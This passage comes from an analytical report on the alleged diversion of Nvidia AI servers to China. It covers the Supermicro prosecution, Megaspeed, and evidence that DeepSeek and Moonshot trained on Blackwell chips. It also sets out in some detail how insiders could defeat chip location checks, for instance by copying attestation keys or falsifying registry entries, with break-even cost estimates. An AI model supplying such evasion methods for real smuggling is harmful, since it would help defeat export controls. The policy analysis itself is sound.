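In March 2026 federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York charged three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Wally Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and led business development. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Willy Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) gives the docket number as 1:26-cr-00100.

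The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly put them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives also allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the allocations.

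The alleged conspirators therefore worked on both sides of each sale, with Super Micro's compliance team between them. According to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, the intermediary became one of Super Micro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in one quarter.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" were diverted over the whole scheme, so the full amount is probably higher. Headlines often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, but prosecutors have published a figure only for those weeks.

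If an eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $500,000, the $510 million would cover roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The low end is close to the estimate for Earthmade's entire scheme, and these chips allegedly moved in a few weeks. The full $2.5 billion would cover 40,000 to 67,000 chips, more than any organised network in the last section handled and typical of a funded buyer.

### Thousands of dummy servers

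The conspirators allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that Sun sent photos and videos of the replicas to one of the auditors, who was elsewhere at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

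Some of the same replicas were ready for a Commerce Department inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes while surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and reports an allegation that Sun lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

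They recommend that inspectors compare everyone's credentials with a list submitted in advance, check the stickers for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. Testing the equipment would probably have exposed the replicas, since a dummy server has nothing inside to switch on. A timed location check would have been even harder to pass, because a replica can't sign a random number. The conspirators would have needed working copies of the attestation keys for thousands of chips, and nothing in the public allegations suggests that they had any.

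Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can look up the quantities on licence applications and export filings, but these are running totals of shipments and don't show what a site holds today. Ordinary exporters don't have to keep inventory logs, but operators in BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year.

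### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the March charges. Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that he pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. It is unclear whether he has agreed to cooperate.

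Liaw pleaded not guilty and was out on a $5 million bond in October, with trial set for 2 November. *Super Micro Aktie*, on a German investor site, reported that the trial began that day, but this is weak evidence. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* described the allegations as not established in court. Chang was a fugitive as of October. Sun's plea is the only known conviction, and it doesn't prove the case against the other two.

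### An Nvidia manager in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang, with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. The prosecutors called Zhang the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

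The case concerns 130 B300 servers, or 1,040 chips if each held eight, far fewer than in the New York case. The B300 is a recent Blackwell chip, so Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can confirm its identity, and a location check could have covered these servers once they were plugged in. Zhang's alleged role is less clear. A manager at the chip designer might be able to vouch for a customer or speed up an allocation, but that is a guess from the job title.

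Taiwanese investigators had already questioned people at Super Micro. ServerNews reports that the company acknowledged in June that four people who worked for it had been detained, and that two later got bail. Super Micro denied that its offices had been raided. It also said its cooperation had helped the authorities seize 50 servers that were fraudulently bought after a sale to an authorised reseller. These may or may not be among the 130.

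### Megaspeed and other possible way stations

Data-centre operators are well placed to pass chips on to others, because they have an obvious reason to buy thousands of servers and a building that could plausibly house them. In the Singapore server case, prosecutors allege that Aperia promised to use servers itself and then passed them on. The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud. It denies wrongdoing, and US authorities had announced no charges against it when they described their investigation in November 2026.

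Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), and its revenue went from zero to $294 million. Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?* reports, citing the New York Times, that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought more than $4.8 billion of processors and server hardware between June 2024 and February 2026.

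International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* reports that The New York Times also found nearly $2 billion worth of the chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Renting out chips this way was legal at the time, and those chips would have passed a location check. But investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The public figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out, because they don't show where all the remaining hardware is.

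Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports the later steps, citing a joint government statement. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean authorities visited Megaspeed the same month. If the trade records are right, Speedmatrix kept buying for another eight months. It may have bought from other sellers, since Nvidia's list doesn't bind the rest of the supply chain, or the later purchases may not have included Nvidia chips.

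Megaspeed's filings may also be a poor guide to who ran it. Alice Huang reportedly stepped down as managing director in November 2023, when a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong took over the company. But BIS agents interviewed her during their June 2025 visit, when Business Today describes her as chief executive. A chip registry that copied the owner's name from company filings could also fail to show who runs the company.

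On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on the list, and licences are usually refused. The listing bars Megaspeed from American-made semiconductors, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS also listed six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Mỹ đưa Megaspeed vào danh sách đen*. Eleven days earlier, Megaspeed had said it was investigating its own practices and welcomed appropriate scrutiny, as AFP reported in *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS can list a company without a conviction, and Singapore's investigation continues.

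### When a seller is complicit and when it has been deceived

Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can be liable without being certain. Under BIS's guidance, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, an exporter must also inquire when a transaction has "red flags", and can't "self-blind", meaning avoid information it would rather not have.

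Suppose a new customer orders 200 servers, and a salesperson notices that a shipping company is paying for them. If the salesperson asks why and the customer produces a convincing forged contract, the customer has probably deceived the seller. If the salesperson tells colleagues not to ask, investigators could argue that the seller knew. A salesperson who helps forge the contract is complicit.

Some people at a company can take part in diversion while others there are deceived. Prosecutors say Liaw was one of the people who deceived Super Micro's compliance team. They have not charged Super Micro, but its interests are hard to separate completely from Liaw's, because he was also a director and the sales he allegedly arranged brought the company revenue.

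The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also depends on what suppliers know. One trigger is that a supplier knows a data centre, or several linked ones, will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A supplier might honestly misjudge an operator's plans, but it would be in a much weaker position if it had chosen not to ask.

Location checks would make it harder for sellers to claim they didn't know about diversion. A seller that received a report of 300 chips not responding would have a dated red flag in its own records. Some sellers may prefer not to receive such reports, which is one reason to send them to BIS at the same time.

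### Criticism of the sellers, and their replies

In October 2026 US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Critics could cite the example of Megaspeed, which Nvidia appointed a cloud partner four days after the company's ownership changed, according to Financial Express. A sudden change of owner is a reason to ask questions, but the public record doesn't show what Nvidia asked or what answers it got.

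The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called for stronger due-diligence laws in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). It recalled that Nvidia had once dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and claimed there was no evidence of any diversion. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors grey markets for chips, told Gerut that the industry's compliance culture had not kept up. He may well be right, but he has a commercial interest in that view.

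Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, and Democrats in Congress later opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation. Reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added to the pressure. Nvidia's board ordered an independent investigation, and the company said it had no reason to believe that national security had been compromised. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected sales to Megaspeed.

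Nvidia replied to the wider criticism in May 2026 by saying that its partners must commit to strict compliance and that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The failed Thai orders partly support this. The Megaspeed case reflects less well on Nvidia, which stopped selling to the company only after Commerce had asked for records, about a year after the purchases began.

Super Micro's defence is that a few people broke its rules. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement* (2026), issued the day the New York charges became public, the company said it was not a defendant, had put Liaw and Chang on leave and had ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw later left the board. In August the company said an independent review had found that its current senior management, which no longer included Liaw, did not know about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News's *Super Micro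 contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Singapore's home affairs ministry said in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation to its investigation, while the company said it had been responsive. Shareholders are also suing Super Micro. According to ServerNews' *Акционеры подали иск против Supermicro*, they claim that a former executive decided how many Nvidia racks each customer received and corresponded about chips that later went to China. Super Micro denies that this executive had any role in allocation.

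### What an insider could corrupt in a location check

The insiders in these cases allegedly had influence over orders, paperwork and warehouses. A location scheme would create new records and new jobs, giving diverters a reason to recruit the people who keep those records or do those jobs. The table compares what each kind of insider might offer. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has yet tested a scheme against corrupt staff.

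| Insider | Public example | What the insider could offer | Effect on a timed location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales or allocation manager | Liaw and Chang (alleged) | Scarce servers, accepted end-user papers | Small once the chips are online |
| Data-centre or warehouse staff | Company-1's executives (alleged) | False site records, staged inspections | Moderate; replicas can't reply, but staff could explain away missing chips |
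| Registry clerk | None known | Missing entries, false owners, false retirements | Large for the chips affected, because nobody expects them to report |
| Person who reviews failed checks | None known | A harmless explanation for each alert | Large until somebody else reviews the same alerts |
| Staff who install or certify keys | None known | Copied keys, or valid certificates for the wrong device | Very large; a device in the permitted country could answer for a chip in China |

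The registry is probably the easiest technical part to corrupt, because a clerk can mark a chip as scrapped without understanding cryptography. A few false entries would pass for ordinary breakdowns, but hundreds would not. Registry fraud therefore suits a diverter who takes a few chips from each of many sites better than one who wants to empty a data centre.

Omissions are worse than false entries because they leave no record to check. If sellers registered their own exports, a dishonest manager could leave out a crate of chips. The manufacturer should therefore create each chip's entry when it makes the chip. The seller could then change the owner or location in the entry but couldn't delete it.

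Far fewer insiders have access to keys. The manufacturer has to put a private key in each chip or have the chip generate one, and then certify the matching public key as genuine. If chips generate their own keys, there is no central file of private keys to steal, although a dishonest employee might still certify a false device. Sales managers like those in the New York case would probably have no access to either process. An assessor should therefore ask which systems an insider can reach and give little weight to seniority on its own.

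A diverter who bought keys from a corrupt insider would need far fewer chips to break even. The technical attack in the earlier illustration broke even at about 105 chips if there was no legal risk. If an insider sold copied keys for $200,000 in total and each cost $50 to use, the diverter would break even at about 20 chips.

An insider is also one more person who might confess, boast or get caught. In an example with invented figures, the insider route breaks even at about 221 chips if there is a 20% chance of losing $10 million, compared with 316 for the technical attack. If the insider's involvement raises the chance of getting caught to 30%, the insider route breaks even at about 322 chips and loses its advantage. A location-check scheme should therefore try to make insiders easy to catch as well as hard to recruit.

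### Which duties to separate

Whoever earns money from a sale shouldn't also confirm that the buyer is genuine. Super Micro partly met this standard by keeping its compliance team separate from its sales staff, but the team relied on records that the alleged conspirators had prepared and on an auditor who accepted the buyer's hospitality. The compliance team also needs evidence that neither the sales staff nor the buyer prepared. For instance, the seller's auditor could collect serial numbers directly from running machines instead of using the buyer's photographs.

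Avellar and Grunewald divide verification work among BIS, exporters and independent auditors whom BIS would accredit. No accreditation system exists yet, but if BIS creates one, it could choose the auditor for each site and keep the audit date from both buyer and seller. An auditor chosen and paid by the buyer would have a reason to be lenient.

The registry could record a transfer only after the seller, the buyer and somebody with no stake in the sale confirm it, and BIS could hold a copy that none of them can edit. Issuing a certificate for a new key could require approval from two people, while a third reviews the log. If one employee in 50 would take a bribe, and each decided independently, the chance that two randomly chosen employees would both take one would be 1 in 2,500. The real chance is higher, because corrupt staff may recruit their friends and a senior manager can put pressure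 on both employees.

If prosecutors in Taiwan are right, an Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees took part in the same scheme, so requiring one person from each company to approve a transfer might not have stopped it. At least one person who can block a transfer should work outside the sales chain, for BIS or an accredited auditor, and should receive reports of failed checks directly, not through the seller.

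## AI companies that buy diverted chips

Companies that run the chips for years have the most reason to defeat a location check, but no Chinese AI developer is a defendant in any of the prosecutions described so far. The evidence against such developers comes from officials, unnamed press sources and numerical traces in the developers' published models.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, faces the most detailed allegations. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Blackwell chips. In the alleged scheme, summarised in PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, which were allowed to buy such chips, ordered them, and smugglers then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China under false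 descriptions. Nvidia called this "far-fetched" and said it had received no tips about phantom data centres. DeepSeek reportedly denied using Blackwells and said it trained on Huawei's Ascend 910C and on the H800, a Hopper chip that Nvidia had adapted for the Chinese market.

If The Information is right, the chips would have passed a location check while they were installed in Southeast Asia and failed any check after that. A scheme that checked each site only once, at installation, would have missed the diversion.

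Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* carries the report. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. DeepSeek didn't respond, and the Chinese embassy objected to the politicisation of trade but didn't address the claim. The official and The Information may have relied on the same intelligence, so their accounts may not be independent.

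The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model, which DeepSeek released as V4 in April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations points out in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4's technical report doesn't name the training chips, although the V3 paper did. The omission is only weak evidence, since many developers publish little about their hardware, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*.

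### Traces in the published weights

Better evidence came on 12 November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify chips from a model's weights. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. It divides this job among parallel workers on the GPU, and the number of workers depends on the type of chip. With 48 workers, one might fill positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same numbers would land at positions 1, 41 and 81.

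Training overwrites most of these starting values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of chip layout and seed (the number that starts the random sequence) for any that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the matches on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, while an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3.

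DePue found patterns associated with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. He also tested his detection method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

The method can't show where a chip was, who owned it or how the developer got access to it. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the traces support "without proving" the inference that the developers also used Blackwells for training. A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same pattern. DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. Such AMD chips are also restricted.

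The study has had little outside verification so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the developers concerned. By mid-November no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical GPUs, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

DeepSeek very probably had access to Blackwells and probably trained on them, since it would have little reason to set up a model on new chips and then move it to older ones. It is much less certain that those chips were in China. The Information reported B100s and B200s, which fits V4-Flash, but the pattern in the larger V4-Pro matches a GB200 or GB300. DeepSeek may therefore have used at least two groups of chips, possibly in different countries.

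### Moonshot in Thailand

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using them in Thailand. He said Moonshot had "likely" used them for training (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*). He published no evidence. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot didn't immediately respond.

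A year earlier, Kratsios had played down chip smuggling, saying it "probably gets more airtime than it should" because the racks weigh tonnes. Combs (2025), in *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*, also reports his view that large training runs at foreign data centres were "pretty easy to flag". His later accusation is a little more believable because it contradicts these reassurances. But he made it while also accusing Moonshot of copying an American model, so he had a reason to make the case against the company look strong.

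Whether this was legal depends on what "acquired" means. If Moonshot bought the servers through a Thai company that lied about the user, the purchase was diversion, because US rules since October 2023 have barred exports for companies headquartered in China even when the servers go to a third country. If a Thai operator owned the servers and rented them to Moonshot, many lawyers would have considered the arrangement legal.

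### When renting is lawful

AI companies can rent chips abroad on a very large scale. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, would cost more than $2.5 billion. Such a rental isn't evidence that ByteDance bought diverted chips.

BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity isn't exporting anything to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered rentals where a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive surprise. An assessor should record a rental from 2024 or 2025 as disputed and not grade the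 customer as a diverter because of the rental alone.

The legal position has been clearer since the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026. According to National Law Review, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed the rule's limit of 12 million points of total processing performance. If ByteDance's chips in Malaysia are B200s, their total is more than 100 times the limit.

Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 by a simple count. The rule excludes computing used only for a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that picks the next video, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ByteDance might qualify for this exclusion for some of its capacity, but not for chips that also train language models.

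### Other lawful substitutes

Companies can also buy some Nvidia chips legally. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse license applications for the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to American customers. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

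The Chinese government slowed deliveries. In the three months to 26 July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片*. Sales of licensed Hopper products reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

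Nvidia hasn't said how many H200s it delivered. If the whole $2.4 billion was for H200s at $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. This is consistent with a Reuters report that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At the same price, those would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. Either the 600,000 figure is too high or Nvidia hadn't booked most of those chips as sold.

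Ten thousand H200s are a serious substitute for B300s. Their total processing performance equals that of about 2,900 B300s, roughly the size of the cluster that DePue's study estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This comparison somewhat overstates the H200s' usefulness, because a cluster with more chips needs more networking and electricity to do the same work.

Chinese companies can also use chips inside the United States. As FDD noted in March, those operating there can buy advanced chips freely, and the remote-access rule doesn't cover American data centres. Chips bought this way can also be diverted. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

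Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers use domestic AI chips fairly often for inference (running finished models) but rarely for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. However, Zhipu (Z.ai) says it trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, and Soha reports a similar claim by Meituan about its language model LongCat-2.0. Even when a domestic chip can't train a large model, it can take over inference and free an Nvidia chip for training.

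| Substitute | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on demand for diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | Shipments stopped; several companies hold about 10,000 each | Large for companies that received them, small for the rest |
| Rented chips abroad | Licence needed above 12 million points; 90 days' grace for existing services | Large until November, now shrinking |
| Chips in the United States | Lawful to buy and use there | Possibly large, if the company is willing to work under American jurisdiction |
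| Domestic accelerators | Common for inference, rare for pre-training | Moderate; fewer Nvidia chips needed in total |

### How substitutes limit what a buyer would pay

A company has no reason to spend more on fooling a location check than it would cost to replace the chips lawfully. Suppose a diverted Blackwell costs $80,000 installed, including the smugglers' markup, and renting the same computing power abroad for four years costs $90,000. The company saves $10,000 per chip by keeping the diverted ones in use. With 3,000 chips, it could spend up to $30 million to defeat the check, not counting any risk of punishment.

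Now suppose the company can no longer rent, and its cheapest alternative is to buy domestic chips at $130,000 for each Blackwell they replace. The saving rises to $50,000 per chip, and the most the company could sensibly pay rises to $150 million. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change is probably right. The remote-access rule removes a lawful substitute, so it gives the companies it affects more reason to buy diverted chips and to attack the checks on them.

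Substitutes also change how much risk a company will accept. A company with an H200 licence could lose it if investigators found diverted chips in its data centre, a risk that companies without a licence don't face. Soha reports that the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba and Tencent, two of the approved buyers, still carried Hopper patterns. This is only weak evidence that companies with a lawful supply avoid diverted chips, because the H200s arrived too late to explain most of those models, and models from Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun also showed only Hopper patterns.

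Lawful capacity was already getting expensive before the new rule. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) cites CNBC sources who said Moonshot tried in 2026 to rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe, in groups of 8,000 or more. One source said the proposed terms required Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Operators wanted the money early in case the US government banned the arrangement. None of the sources said Moonshot had closed a deal.

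### Money and engineers

The best public guide to a buyer's budget is the size of its training clusters. DePue's study estimated that the final training run used about 3,000 Blackwells for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Those clusters would cost $210 million and $315 million at $70,000 per GPU, a price the study derived from the reported cost of ByteDance's Malaysian chips. The researchers say they aren't confident in the chip counts, because they can't tell from the weights how long the training took or how efficiently it ran. Moonshot reportedly signed a $150 million rental contract in Indonesia, which at least suggests a budget of similar size.

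A company that spent 5% of the cost of such a cluster on defeating a location check would spend roughly $10 million to $16 million. This is near the middle of the $1 million to $100 million range given earlier for a funded buyer, and just above RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation. The 5% is a guess, but the calculation for substitutes suggests a company could justify spending more.

If an attack cost $20 million to develop, an organised network selling 320 chips would have to recover $62,500 on each one, which is almost the price of the chip. A company with 3,000 chips would pay $6,667 per chip, or about 19 cents per chip-hour if each ran continuously for four years. The company could also reuse the method on its next purchase, unless the manufacturer had changed the design or firmware.

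An AI company with thousands of diverted chips can also use some of them to practise defeating location checks. It could ruin 50 and still have over 98% of its cluster, whereas a reseller loses stock with every chip it ruins.

Public technical work shows that these companies employ strong engineers. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips, which requires people who understand processors at a low level. Meituan says it trained on chips it had developed itself. Some of these skills would also be useful for attacking firmware. A company that designs its own chips would know whom to hire to extract an attestation key, but nothing in the public record shows that any AI developer has tried to do so.

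Some evidence also suggests that these companies can defeat identity checks in bulk. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms. Anthropic competes with all three, and its claim concerns accounts, not hardware. If the claim is true, the companies already have staff who can run large numbers of false identities, which would be useful against a chip registry.

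### What such a company has to lose

A company with foreign customers, investors and suppliers may decide that a few thousand diverted chips aren't worth the risk. Moonshot's reported cancellation of a $150 million contract for B300 capacity in Indonesia supports this. *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (Exame, 2026), citing The Information, says the company cancelled after Washington announced the remote-access rule. Moonshot hasn't confirmed the deal. The data-centre operator may also have wanted to end it, because the operator, not Moonshot, would have needed a licence.

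Other evidence suggests more tolerance for risk. One of CNBC's sources said Moonshot kept looking for chips in Europe after the White House accused it over Thailand and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Renting chips in Europe was arguably still lawful, so this shows persistence more than a willingness to break the law. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* notes that DeepSeek released V4 under a licence that lets anyone use the model for free, so the company may have less to lose abroad than most. Sanctions could stop foreigners from paying DeepSeek but couldn't remove copies of the model they had already downloaded.

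A cautious company could also leave the purchase to middlemen and avoid asking where the chips came from. This works well today because a Shenzhen trader signs the papers, the trader's contacts take the legal risk, and the AI company can say it bought computers from a Chinese supplier.

Location checks would make that story harder to maintain, because somebody has to keep fooling the check for as long as the chips run. If the chips are in the company's own building and its staff maintain them, it can't plausibly blame altered firmware on a trader who left two years ago. A company that wanted deniability would probably rent from a Chinese data-centre operator that owned the diverted chips. The operator would carry out the attack, perhaps with money or engineers from its customer. This arrangement would change who performs the attack but would not greatly reduce the resources behind it.

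### Grading the tier

These grades apply only if the allegations are true. The amounts of money are the 5% estimates above.

| Attribute | DeepSeek (alleged) | Moonshot (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Money for an attack | About $10 million | About $16 million |
| Laboratory access | None shown; could rent or buy | None shown; could rent or buy |
| Insider help | Possibly operators of phantom data centres | None shown |
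| Chips | 2,000 to 2,300 reported as smuggled | Number in Thailand unknown; about 4,500 of any origin estimated for Kimi K3 |
| Loss if caught | Small for staff in China; some foreign business | Small for staff in China; access to rented capacity abroad |
| Closest tier | Funded buyer | Funded buyer if it bought the servers; outside the scale if it rented them lawfully |

Both companies fit this tier's starting grade, which is OC4 without a state's powers. If a ministry gave one of them access to a national laboratory, that case would belong with state programmes.

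A case probably belongs in this tier if the final user paid before the middleman placed the order, as Hsu's customer did in the Gatekeeper case, and if that user runs large models. An order for one generation of chip, matching network equipment and delivery to one site also suggests a company building a cluster, since a trader buying stock will take whatever sells. Questions about cooling or cabling suggest the same, as do visits from engineers to test the machines. Blackwell patterns in a published model are a reason to look for such evidence, but they can't replace it, because rented chips leave the same patterns.

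The most common mistake in grading a diversion case is to consider only the middleman's resources, when the AI company buying the chips may be able to fund a stronger attack. Suppose police arrest four traders who have shipped 3,000 chips to one AI company. The traders have $500,000 between them and no engineers, so an assessor grades the case as an organised network and concludes that a check costing $5 million to defeat would have stopped it. But the AI company could defeat that check for $1,667 per chip, about 2% of what each diverted chip cost in the earlier example. It could give the tool to the traders, or install it after delivery without telling them.

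The opposite mistake is also possible, since some networks sell to universities and small firms that couldn't pay for any attack. If the records don't identify the customer, the assessor should grade the case twice, once for the traders alone and once for the traders backed by a funded buyer.

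## State intelligence and military programmes

The unidentified customer behind a network may also be a government body. Chinese military units and the universities that work with them have sought Nvidia chips for years, often through published tenders, so their demand is better documented than that of the AI companies.

### Tenders and purchases

Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* describes a study by WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm that reviewed about 3,800 Chinese procurement records. The study found about 500 instances between 2019 and 2025 in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, sought Nvidia products. These included the A100, the H100 and two versions adapted for China, the A800 and H800. Some of the units simulated nuclear explosions or ran war games. One cybersecurity unit wanted A100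 servers for a password-cracking tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that the PLA worked through a network of institutions and commercial firms.

Not all of the 500 instances were diversions, because the period starts three years before the US restricted these chips, and a tender shows only that a unit wanted to buy something. John Costello, who wrote the study, says it proves "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. Some purchases succeeded, but the press accounts give no count. If each of the 500 had led to the delivery of one eight-chip server, the total would be 4,000 chips in seven years, less than half the number Earthmade may have shipped in two years.

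Bloomberg News reviewed more recent records, dated from June 2025 onwards (*Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, carried by The Straits Times). At least seven universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry were seeking H200s. Many institutions wanted only a single eight-GPU server. Bloomberg found no export violations and couldn't tell whether any of the seven had obtained the chips.

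By November 2026 there was firmer evidence about one of them, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which conducts research related to missiles and military aircraft and has been on the Entity List since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the university bought two H200s, and CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports an earlier purchase of two more. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a smaller order by another blacklisted institution.

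| Buyer | Date in 2026 | What it obtained | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
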